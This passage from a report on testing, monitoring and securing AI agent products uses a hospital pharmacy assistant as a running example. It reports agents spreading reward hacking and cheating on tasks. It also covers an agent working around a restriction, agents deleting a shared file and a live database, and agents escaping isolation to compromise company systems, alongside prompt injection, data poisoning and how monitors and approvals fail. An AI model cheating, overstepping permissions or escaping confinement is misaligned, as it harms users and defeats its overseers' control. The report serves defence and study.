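A single run can be misleading when outputs vary. Regression tests check whether a change has damaged something that used to work, but one practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that "the regression test itself is broken" because identical runs got different scores.

Suppose the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of handling each of 100 test emails correctly, and its errors are independent. Its score then has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Gaps of up to 8 points could be due to chance, so a version that scores 93 may be no better than a predecessor that scored 88. Running each version ten times and averaging the scores narrows this range to about 2.6 points.

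The vendor also has to decide whether the assistant must succeed every time or only once. With a 90 per cent chance per attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). One success may be enough for a developer who can discard bad drafts, but a pharmacy that submits every order needs the assistant to succeed every time. Repeating the tests won't show how the assistant handles kinds of email that are missing from the test set.

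Each trial costs money, and one practitioner said that running the full evaluation after every change would be too expensive. To reduce the cost, teams run a small, representative subset of the tests after most changes. They also test in stages, running the expensive tests only on versions that pass the cheap ones.

Repeated trials of one agent may also fail to predict what several agents will do together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94 per cent when the teammate's cheat was accepted and 34 per cent when an AI reviewer rejected it, so rejection offered only limited protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2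 per cent of the others. If the pharmacy's vendor plans to use one agent to read emails and another to place orders, it should test them together, with a shared record that includes some bad behaviour.

### Setting a release threshold

Engineers used to ordinary software may expect every test to pass. An interviewee at Microsoft had to explain to colleagues that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable, because they showed the limits of the system. But a vendor still has to check what kind of failures they are. It might require that 95 per cent of summaries are clear and complete, and separately that fewer than 1 in 1,000 gives the wrong medicine or strength. The second requirement needs a far longer test. For 95 per cent confidence that it is met, the system would have to summarise about 3,000 emails without such an error.

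Comparing an AI product with the current way of working can help set the threshold, but only 39 per cent of Pan and colleagues' respondents compared their agents with existing software or staff. Such comparisons are hard when the existing process combines people, documents and several programs.

The vendor should set the pass mark before it sees the results and limit the number of attempts. If the pass mark is 93 out of 100, an assistant that handles 90 per cent of emails correctly has about a 21 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the vendor reruns the test after each failure, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 50 per cent.

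A staged release can catch some of the faults that tests missed. All the teams interviewed at Microsoft released new features to small groups first, beginning with staff, and widened the audience if nothing went wrong. One team learned from its first group that its new feature was "pretty buggy". Staged release works well for frequent, visible faults, but the first users may differ from later ones. Experienced pharmacy staff who volunteer to try the assistant will probably notice mistakes that staff at a busier pharmacy would miss.

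### Limiting steps and keeping people in the loop

Many teams make an unreliable agent usable by limiting how much it does between human checks. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. Of the 60 who answered, 68 per cent said at most ten, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of success, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 61 per cent chance of completing 50.

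Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the agent's tasks in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. In other cases the agent only writes a report, or suggests an action that an engineer carries out. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can spot errors before they reach a customer.

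These limits are sensible, but the study cannot show that they made the systems succeed, because Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a trial or full use. They also recruited largely through professional networks, and practice may have changed since 2025. The agent that worked for nearly an hour to get round a restriction had evidently gone well beyond ten supervised steps.

Human approval also depends on giving reviewers no more than they can read. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described reviewers who began to give up when faced with 10,000 or 20,000 lines of generated code. Similarly, a pharmacist who can properly check six high-risk orders a day may approve them by habit if the vendor sends her 300, and her review would then prevent few errors.

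### Recording what happens in use

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries and found that 77 per cent monitored their systems after release. Of all respondents, 47 per cent used automated methods, 19 per cent monitored manually and 9 per cent relied on user feedback. About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in use, compared with about half of those who did not. Unmonitored systems may have fewer problems, perhaps because they are simpler, but their owners may also fail to notice problems.

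The vendor of an AI agent needs to log every action the agent attempts, along with the version of its instructions. For example, an assistant that orders medication might order the right insulin after trying to cancel two other orders, and a log of completed orders would show no problem.

Privacy can limit who reads these logs. Developers at Microsoft could not look at the outputs that business customers received, so they had to find indirect signals. Some counted how often a model apologised, since an apology may mean it could not do the task. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped little because few users gave them. Indirect signals can also miss the worst errors. Counting apologies, for example, would not catch a model that confidently states the wrong strength of morphine.

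### How rarely reviewers see a rare failure

Human review of live outputs can miss rare failures for weeks. Suppose the vendor's assistants summarise 50,000 emails a day for hospitals in several countries, and 1 summary in 10,000 gives the wrong strength of a medicine. That makes five failures a day. If staff review a random 1 per cent of the summaries, or 500 a day, the number of failures they can expect to see is

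50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.05 a day

or one about every 20 days. By then the assistants have produced about 100 wrong summaries. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the reviewers see none at all in those 20 days (0.9999^10,000), and this assumes that they recognise every failure in front of them. A staged release to 1 per cent of users has the same limit, because it too produces only 500 summaries a day.

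Changes in the rate of a rare failure are even harder to notice. If the rate doubles, reviewers will see a failure about every 10 days instead of every 20, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A tenfold rise would be clearer, because they would see one about every two days.

Reviewers can find more failures by choosing which summaries to check than by checking slightly more of them. If an automatic check flags 500 summaries a day and half of all failures are among them, reviewers will see 2.5 failures a day for the same effort. But the vendor can't estimate the overall failure rate from flagged summaries alone, and the check may miss an entire category of error. Reviewers could spend most of their time on flagged outputs and also review a smaller random sample to look for failures the check misses.

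### Noticing that something has changed

Monitoring tools often check for distribution shift by comparing recent inputs with older ones. This can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, for example when flu season increases orders for antibiotics. It can also miss a serious change. If a wholesaler starts counting in packs of ten instead of single boxes, the numbers in its emails may look about the same, but an order for 40 now brings 400 boxes.

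Comparing the assistant's outputs with the right answers would be more reliable, but those answers often arrive late or never. The pharmacy may learn within two days that a delivery was wrong, but may never learn that the assistant ignored a useful offer of a substitute, since nobody checks the emails it dismissed.

Someone also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alert. Suppose the vendor checks 50 measures every hour, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Staff will get about 12 false alarms a day. If a real problem occurs once a month, they will see about 360 false alarms for each real one, and will probably start to ignore the alerts. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real faults.

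In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, the challenge practitioners raised most often was the extra work and cost of monitoring, including false alarms, followed by the difficulty of setting monitors up. Only about a third of the participants answered the question about challenges, so this ranking is based on roughly 30 people.

### When the provider changes the model

An AI product can change even when its vendor has not modified it, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". When a provider updates its model, agents built on it may plan differently, use their tools differently, or fail at something they used to do well. Even an improved model can cause problems, because teams often write rules to make up for an older model's weaknesses, and those rules can limit a stronger one.

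Testing after a change of model or prompt was already difficult before agents. In the 2024 Microsoft study, about 40 per cent of respondents reported this difficulty, and one interviewee said they had "to go through everything again". Some teams split users equally between the old and new models to compare them. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents.

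A test of one model may reveal little about another, as differences in cheating rates show. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

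The problem can also arise when a vendor switches between models from the same provider. Gray Swan's figures for two newer Google models are 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A vendor that tested its assistant on Neon and then switched to Hydrogen, perhaps to save money, could not assume its earlier results still held.

These rates do not predict how often the pharmacy assistant would cheat. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, and the vendor's instructions and limits might make cheating rarer or harmless. But the gap between models is so wide that the vendor should repeat every test that depends on the model when the provider changes it. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the vendor may first notice it through a daily check on old invoices.

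### Finding the cause

Detecting a fault is often easier than finding its cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic sources on monitoring and 57 others, such as preprints and monitoring companies' websites. The most frequently reported challenge was tracing a fault to its root cause (31 of the 94 sources), followed by organisational and skill gaps (30). Software mostly handled detection and alerts, while people did much of the setting up of monitors and investigating of faults.

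Suppose the assistant orders ten times as much saline as the hospital needs. The wholesaler may have changed its units, a technician may have mistyped the stock record, the vendor may have edited the instructions, the provider may have updated the model, or the ordering software may have converted boxes into packs incorrectly. Each team can check its own part and find nothing unusual.

An investigator can replay the saved case and change one part at a time, for example by using the old model with the new instructions. This is slow because the same input can produce different outputs. If the fault appears in 5 per cent of runs, she needs 59 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. She needs at least as many replays with the old model to conclude that it never had the fault. If the log omits the model version or the stock record as it stood that morning, she can't replay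 the case.

Naveed and colleagues divided an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers, and the business process that uses the result. No source they reviewed covered monitoring for all five layers, and only eight covered four. If ordering software mishandled saline orders, for example, the monitoring might therefore show unexplained errors by the model.

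Organisational gaps slow the search further. Data engineers may own the stock feed, developers the instructions and an operations team the servers, but nobody is responsible for the order as a whole. Another detector won't fix this, yet research and products have concentrated on detection. In the review, nine sources reported difficulty measuring drift and 18 offered ways to address it. Thirty reported organisational and skill gaps, but only ten offered help, mostly simpler tools and guidance.

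These counts show how often sources discuss each problem, not how often it occurs. The evidence that monitoring products work is also weak. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Most of the untested claims came from vendors' websites. Buyers would benefit from planting a few known faults during a trial to see how many the product finds, how quickly it finds them, and whether its alerts help anyone locate them.

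### Rolling back or repairing

In the 2025 survey, 44 per cent of respondents said it took one to two days to find and fix a problem, and about 40 per cent said three days or more. Delays this long let many errors through when a system produces a large number of outputs. For example, a fault that affects 2 per cent of 50,000 daily outputs produces 3,000 bad outputs in three days.

Rolling back to the last good version is often faster than finding the cause, but the vendor must be able to restore everything that affects the system's behaviour. Some of the practitioners Lyu and colleagues interviewed save each version of an agent's written instructions with the matching code. If the vendor restores old code but keeps new instructions, the combination is untested. The vendor also can't restore a model that its provider has withdrawn.

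A permanent repair might be a new instruction, a fixed rule in the ordering software or a retrained model. The vendor should add the failed case and several variations to its tests, because a repair may work for one email but not for others like it. Automatic retraining needs particular care, since if the recent data include a week of tenfold saline orders, the model may learn to repeat the mistake.

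Having another AI agent make the repair is quick, but this practice received the lowest rating of any in Lyu and colleagues' survey. One developer described giving a bug to an AI system because people could no longer understand the code, then relying on regression tests to check the fix. That can be adequate when the tests are good, but if the original fault got through because the tests were incomplete, passing them is poor evidence that the repair is safe.

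The vendor also needs to decide who can authorize a rollback and on what evidence. If a night engineer must first find the cause, or wait for managers to agree on who is responsible, the assistant will keep sending orders. A better rule would let the engineer restore the earlier version as soon as the error rate crosses an agreed limit, and investigate the cause later.

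## Why companies find AI products hard to secure

Monitoring may alert a vendor to an attack on its product, but practitioners disagree about how to prevent attacks. Some think existing cybersecurity applies to AI products as it does to any other digital system. Others think AI has weaknesses that need their own defences. BSI's interviewees saw merit in both views, since they wanted existing cybersecurity standards to cover AI but also described new ways to fool it.

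If the pharmacy assistant is ordinary software, the hospital's security team can protect it with the tools it already has. Otherwise the hospital also needs someone who understands how adversaries attack models.

### The case for existing cybersecurity

An AI product contains much more than a model. The pharmacy assistant has user accounts, a database, a link to the ordering software and updates from several suppliers. An intruder with an administrator's password doesn't need to attack the model. Security teams have long experience with these other parts. A hospital that spends its budget defending the model against unusual attacks may leave an easier way in through them.

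An October 2026 test of Anthropic's defences supports this view. Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, used AI agents to attack the company under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, according to Cathedral, the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, not through Anthropic's model. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and staff messages about advanced models.

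Anthropic confirmed the access but called it limited. It said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a business tool (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the researchers reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not the model's code, its weights or customers' conversations with it. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair.

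Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the test means. In its draft report, Cathedral warns of a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he said the problem was significant, outside applications cause trouble for companies generally, and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

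On either account, the agents got in through ordinary business software. If days of work against Anthropic's own systems failed and the agents then got in through a supplier's tool, the company's purchasing decisions mattered more than any special property of its model. A single test can't show how often this happens, but AI agents make it easier to search for ordinary weaknesses, so companies have less time to fix them.

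### The case for defences specific to AI

Ordinary security work often means finding and fixing flaws, such as a bug or a stolen password. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on trained models that don't need such a flaw.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, so engineers who review the code will find nothing wrong. Mink and colleagues report that attackers poisoned VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and made its detector flag harmless files.

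Other attackers fool a model without altering it, by crafting an input, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers used crafted inputs to get past facial recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and impersonate its customers. A firewall would not have stopped them, because they gave the system a picture of a face, which it was designed to accept.

A model can also leak information about its training data. An outsider may be able to work out from the model's answers to ordinary questions whether a particular record was in that data, or even recover part of the record. A hospital could therefore secure its patient database and still expose patients by letting outsiders question a model trained on it.

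Companies have no simple patch for these attacks. Researchers have published many defences that work against known methods, but most fail once attackers adapt to them. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, for example that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. These usually make the model less accurate, more complex or larger.

Language models are also hard to secure because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one text, which is why prompt injection works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts them with databases, where a programmer can fix a command in advance and leave a slot for the user's input, so that the database never treats that input as a command. Developers have tried marking outside material as data and training models not to obey it, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around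 both. The paper conjectures that they always will, although nobody has proved this.

A model that never followed instructions in outside material would also be less useful. For example, if a wholesaler emails that vaccine orders will need a batch code from Monday, the pharmacy assistant should follow that instruction. Even perfect separation of instructions from outside material would not stop every attack. A forged email could falsely state that a medicine is no longer available, without giving any instructions, and the assistant might order a worse substitute.

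### What practitioners knew and did

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations. Most had no tools to protect their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance, according to Mink and colleagues.

Mink and colleagues then asked why so few companies had defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website, for an average of 80 minutes each. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence.

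Many participants had never had a reason to learn about attacks on models. Their employers' security training covered passwords and fraudulent emails, and their university and online courses rarely mentioned such attacks. Several assumed that security had nothing to do with their work. One called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields", and others worried about leaks of data but not about leaks from a model trained on it. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, had been given tasks that explicitly included attacks on models. Those who looked for help mostly found research papers, which they considered hard to read and even harder to apply.

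The interviewees also had trouble judging the risk. Almost none had tested a model against an adversary before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. Even people who wanted a defence faced obstacles. It was often unclear who was responsible for protecting the model, the machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and few defences were ready to use in a product. Freelancers may know less about their clients' security than permanent staff do, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

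The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024) surveyed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024. Of the 239 already using AI, 40 per cent had security practices specifically for AI, 47 per cent had none and 13 per cent didn't know. Among firms that had bought AI off the shelf, the share with such practices was 31 per cent.

Ninety per cent of all the businesses had some general arrangement for managing cyber risk, but among firms that had no AI-specific practices or planned none, only 10 per cent (about 14 firms) said their general practices covered AI. Another 14 per cent had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it, and 14 per cent said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. So most of these firms had not really taken a side in the disagreement.

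A firm answering "yes" in this survey is not strong evidence that it is protected either. Of the firms with current or planned practices, 29 per cent couldn't say what these were. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was "firewalls for AI", which could mean several things. DSIT warns that the results do not represent British business as a whole. Large and medium-sized firms were over-represented, and only 3 per cent of the businesses called took part.

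In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals with experience in security, privacy or machine learning. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. They also had students at Carnegie Mellon University try two puzzles that involved poisoning a practice model's training data, and found that the puzzles were a good way to interest students in the subject.

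The finding about professionals fits what Mink and colleagues heard, but it comes from only 12 people, so one or two different answers could reverse it. One of the two tests for machine learning gave a p-value of 0.056 and one of the tests for security gave 0.035, both close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the survey is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

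The questions and respondents differed between these studies, so they can't show how quickly awareness has grown. They do suggest that model builders and security staff still work separately in many companies. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also prioritized the quality of their agents' work over security. The change since 2020 is easier to see in the products. Companies now sell agents that can run commands and change files, and they have had to give customers some way to control them.

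### What agent products do now

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 research papers and 21 agent products, mostly for coding, office work or operating a computer. It sorts the defences that involve people into five kinds.

| Defence | How it works | Products, out of 21 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Someone sets which files, programs or networks the agent can use | 16 | 4 |
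| Runtime approval | A person accepts or rejects an action just before the agent takes it | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | Someone writes rules about what the agent may do | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Someone marks sources as trusted or untrusted, and software tracks the marks | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Software checks each action against the user's original request | 0 | 5 |

#### Approvals

With runtime approval, the agent pauses before a sensitive action and shows the user what it is about to do. This can stop an attack that the model has failed to detect. If a forged email causes the AI pharmacy assistant to try to change a delivery address, the pharmacist sees the new address and can reject it.

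Approval works only if the user reads the request. Wang and colleagues point out that one coding task can produce dozens of requests, one for each file the agent changes or command it runs. People then start to approve requests without reading them. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces interruptions but also removes the check from every later action of that kind.

Asking a person to approve fewer of an AI assistant's actions can give better protection. Suppose the assistant asks a pharmacist to approve 120 actions a day, and she is so hurried that she catches only 30 per cent of the harmful ones. The vendor adds a program that sends her only the 12 riskiest requests, which include 90 per cent of the harmful ones. If she reads these carefully and catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests among them, she stops 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of all harmful actions.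 Asking her about everything would be better only if the program missed more than two-thirds of the harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues cite an experimental system of this kind that stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful. None of the 21 products used it. A vendor would still have to test such a system against attackers who know how it works, because those attackers will try to make harmful requests look routine.

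#### Limits on scope

Limits on scope need less day-to-day attention. An administrator might let the assistant read the stock records and the pharmacy's inbox but no other hospital system. Software enforces the limit, so nobody has to approve each action, and the assistant can't go beyond it even if an email contains instructions to do so.

An AI agent's default limits affect both how safe it is and how easily people can work with it. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding tool that does not isolate its agent, with OpenAI's Codex, which runs its agent in a container cut off from the network. Loose defaults let people work without interruption but make accidents more likely. Strict defaults are safer, but users keep running into the limits and asking for exceptions.

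Those exceptions tend to accumulate. Suppose the hospital gives the assistant two new permissions a month, each of which it needs for three months. If nobody removes any, the assistant will have 48 permissions after two years but need only about six. An adversary who takes control of it could use all 48. If each permission expired after three months, the assistant would never have more than about six. Yet Wang and colleagues found only two products that could narrow an agent's limits again.

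An AI agent with overly broad permissions can cause damage even without an attacker. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent change the live system even though its task was only development work.

#### Written policies

Written policies vary more in strength. In some products, the user writes rules in plain language and the software adds them to the model's instructions. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent "to promise to behave". The model may ignore a rule by mistake or because a prompt injection contradicts it. Other products use a separate program to enforce the rules, but writing those rules usually takes technical skill. A chief pharmacist can easily write that the assistant must never order more than a week's supply, but she will probably need an engineer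 to turn that sentence into a limit in the ordering software.

#### Defences that no product used

Trust labels and intent anchoring appeared in 13 of the papers but in none of the products. Trust labels would burden users, who would have to decide how far to trust each source of data. Intent anchoring doesn't require this extra work, but it usually relies on a second language model to judge whether an action fits the user's request, and an adversary may be able to fool that model too. The request may also leave out information needed to make that judgment. For example, if a pharmacist asks the assistant to "sort out the saline", no model can determine whether she would accept a different brand.

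Wang and colleagues argue that companies have converged on human control because they learned from experience that it is more reliable. That may be part of the reason, but a count of products can't establish it. An approval button is also easy to build, and it moves some of the responsibility for a bad action from the vendor to the user. The count used public documents up to April 2026, so it could have missed defences that companies keep private. It may also be out of date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites documentation, consulted in October 2026, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines a model's assessment of each action with fixed permission rules.

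### Enforcing rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program. The model can propose any action, but a guard outside it, which the paper calls the reference monitor, checks each proposal against a written policy and allows or blocks it. A fooled model can still propose a harmful action, but it can't carry out any action that the policy forbids.

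The approach rests on principles that are decades old:

- The agent has only the permissions its task requires.
- Every action passes through the monitor, including actions the agent takes indirectly through another program.
- The agent can't alter the monitor or the policy.
- The policy covers where information may go as well as who may read it.
- The design allows for people who misread a request or choose the wrong setting.

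With the limits in the pharmacy's ordering software, for example, staff can see which rule blocked an order, and engineers can check the rules without trying every possible attack. Tightening the policy is also safer than retraining the model, because every order the software already blocked stays blocked.

This mostly settles the disagreement among practitioners. Language models have a weakness that ordinary software lacks, but the most dependable way to contain it comes from ordinary computer security. A hospital's security team already knows how to restrict an account or filter network traffic. But it needs help from people who understand the model to decide which actions to restrict, and to look for poisoned data or leaks, which a monitor that checks actions as they are taken may not detect.

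Writing the policy is the hardest part. A program can check whether an order exceeds 100 boxes, but not whether it is "suspicious". A language model could translate plain instructions into exact rules, but Wang and colleagues cite one such tool that found only about 71 per cent of the rules it should have. The monitor also can't stop a harmful action that the policy allows, such as ordering a medicine no ward needs while staying within the weekly limit, so it is still worth making the model harder to fool.

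It is also difficult to track which information influences a model's output. Suppose the hospital labels supplier emails as untrusted and its stock records as trusted. The model reads both before it proposes an order, and nobody can yet reliably tell which of them influenced the result. To be cautious, the hospital can label the order untrusted, but then nearly every order gets that label, and it no longer helps anyone decide which orders to check.

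Some critics argue that a capable enough agent will eventually break out of any system built to confine it. They can point to an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards. The agents, with no outside attacker directing them, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI had applied security principles incompletely. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service that connected for them.

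The reply is fair, but the incident also shows that even a leading AI developer can overlook an indirect route. Products with narrow jobs are easier to secure. A general coding agent has to run unfamiliar programs and download software, so its builders must secure many routes. The pharmacy assistant only needs to read one inbox and one set of stock records, and to submit orders in a fixed form, so a small vendor has a reasonable chance of checking every route.

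## Skills, suppliers and standards

The vendor needs skilled staff with enough time to cap the assistant's orders or close off an attacker's routes. It also relies on a model provider whose work it cannot inspect, just as the hospital relies on the vendor. Standards could help with both problems, but several AI rules are unfinished or not yet in force.

### Training and support inside companies

Practitioners know more about the risks of AI than they did in 2019, but many still lack the training and support to deal with them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They use "responsible AI" to mean work on fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety and similar concerns.

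Studies published up to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability part of their job, while later studies found more who had. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two surveys with different respondents, although the practitioners may also have learned what interviewers hope to hear.

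In the early studies, fairness checks often began with one employee's concern or with "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with regular testing procedures and specialists in AI ethics or policy. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Training has lagged, and more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. If a biased model has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten measures, it has about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8^10). Other practitioners deleted the column that recorded people's sex and assumed that this dealt with the bias, but the remaining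 columns can reveal the same information, as a postcode can indicate ethnicity in a lender's data.

Specialists also struggle to understand each other. Engineers often can't explain test results to managers, and lawyers and compliance staff often can't turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow. For instance, a policy that the pharmacy assistant must "serve all patients fairly" doesn't specify whether to compare wards, age groups or ethnic groups, or how large a difference is acceptable.

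More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than building and releasing products. Product teams set the deadlines, so reviewers had time only for superficial checks, and some feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. Start-ups had even less time and money for it. A vendor with six engineers is unlikely to hire a fairness specialist, a security engineer and a safety reviewer, so it may have to buy some of that expertise or limit what its product does.

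Over 100 studies found that the available guidance and tools were too general for daily work. Most tools examine a model's outputs and offer little help with labelling data or deciding what to build. Only 19 studies proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development.

The review counts studies rather than companies, so it can't show how many firms have each problem. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what practitioners said about their work, and it can't show that new roles or documents made any product safer. Later studies could also recruit people from specialist jobs that barely existed in 2019, which may exaggerate the growth in awareness.

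Most participants were Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The paper gives the share of studies with US participants as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another. The search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older systems that make predictions. The studies offer little evidence about AI agents or products built on another company's model.

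Spending on AI also seems to have outpaced oversight. *Trust in AI* (2025), from the standards body BSI, surveyed more than 850 business leaders in eight countries in February 2025 and again in August. In August, 62 per cent expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, while 24 per cent said it had an AI governance programme. At least 38 per cent therefore expected to invest more but did not report having a programme.

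Only 30 per cent had a process for assessing the risks of AI tools, and 28 per cent knew what data their business used to train or run them. Forty-eight per cent thought their entire business could continue uninterrupted if generative AI became temporarily unavailable.

The changes between the two polls are harder to interpret. The share of leaders who said formal processes controlled their organisation's use of AI rose from 15 to 47 per cent in six months, but the share who admitted that nobody monitored employees' use of AI also rose, from 10 to 24 per cent. Practice rarely gets both better and worse that fast, so the two groups of respondents may have differed. BSI also sells certification, which gives it a commercial interest in finding a gap, but the leaders had little reason to understate their controls.

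### From model provider to hospital

At least three organisations share responsibility for the pharmacy assistant. The model provider knows how it trained and tested the model, but it has never seen the hospital's stock records. The vendor wrote the assistant's instructions but doesn't know why the provider changed the model. The hospital knows which medicines its patients can't go without, but may know nothing about the provider's or vendor's work.

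Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for this limited view of what other companies in the chain decided. To check whether the assistant orders too little of a medicine that mainly one ethnic group needs, the vendor would need patient data that only the hospital has. To find the cause, it might also need information about the training data that only the provider has.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people in the vendor's position, who build products on models that others have trained. They analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners and sorted 874 AI incidents from a public database. Interviewees who were asked about "AI safety" understood the term broadly and talked about invented answers, leaks of private data, jailbreaks and offensive outputs.

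These developers worried about the models they used but often did little to check a model before choosing it. In the survey, 96 per cent rated checking the content of the data behind a model as very or extremely important. But only five of the 16 interviewees described studying information about a model's risks, and three described examining what was in a data set. Eight relied on other companies to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models and "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

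A large developer's reputation is some evidence about its models, since the developer can afford more testing and has more to lose from a scandal. But that reputation covers the company as a whole, and Gray Swan found large differences even between Google's own models in its tests.

Developers who want to check a model may not find the information they need. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the biggest challenges in the survey, averaging 4.26 out of 5. The ranking means little, because ten of the eleven challenges scored between 4.00 and 4.26. The interviews help explain the complaint about documentation. One practitioner said that published benchmarks often don't match the project's task and field. For example, the pharmacy vendor could learn little from a model's score on a medical exam about whether the model can read pack sizes on an invoice.

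Company rules varied just as much. One interviewee had to encrypt data sets before sending them anywhere, while another's small team relied on a verbal agreement. A third interviewee's company banned "untrusted" third-party software without defining "untrusted", so the team had to decide what counted.

The incident records suggest that developers may pay too little attention to how customers use their products. Irresponsible or unintended use, including relying too much on a model's answers, played a part in 30.9 per cent of the incidents, yet survey respondents rated it the least important concern, though still at 4.21 out of 5. Unreliable or fragile models played a part in 50.3 per cent of incidents, and the data used for a model's original training in only 0.5 per cent. The last figure may understate the role of training data, because the people who report incidents see the wrong answer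 but seldom the data that caused it.

Few of the developers worked on products that could endanger life, and a medical supplier may be more careful than they were. The researchers invited 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them. They recruited five more people from their own contacts, then discarded two of the 18 interviews. Nearly half of the survey respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the method behind most current models. The study is therefore more useful for identifying gaps than for measuring them.

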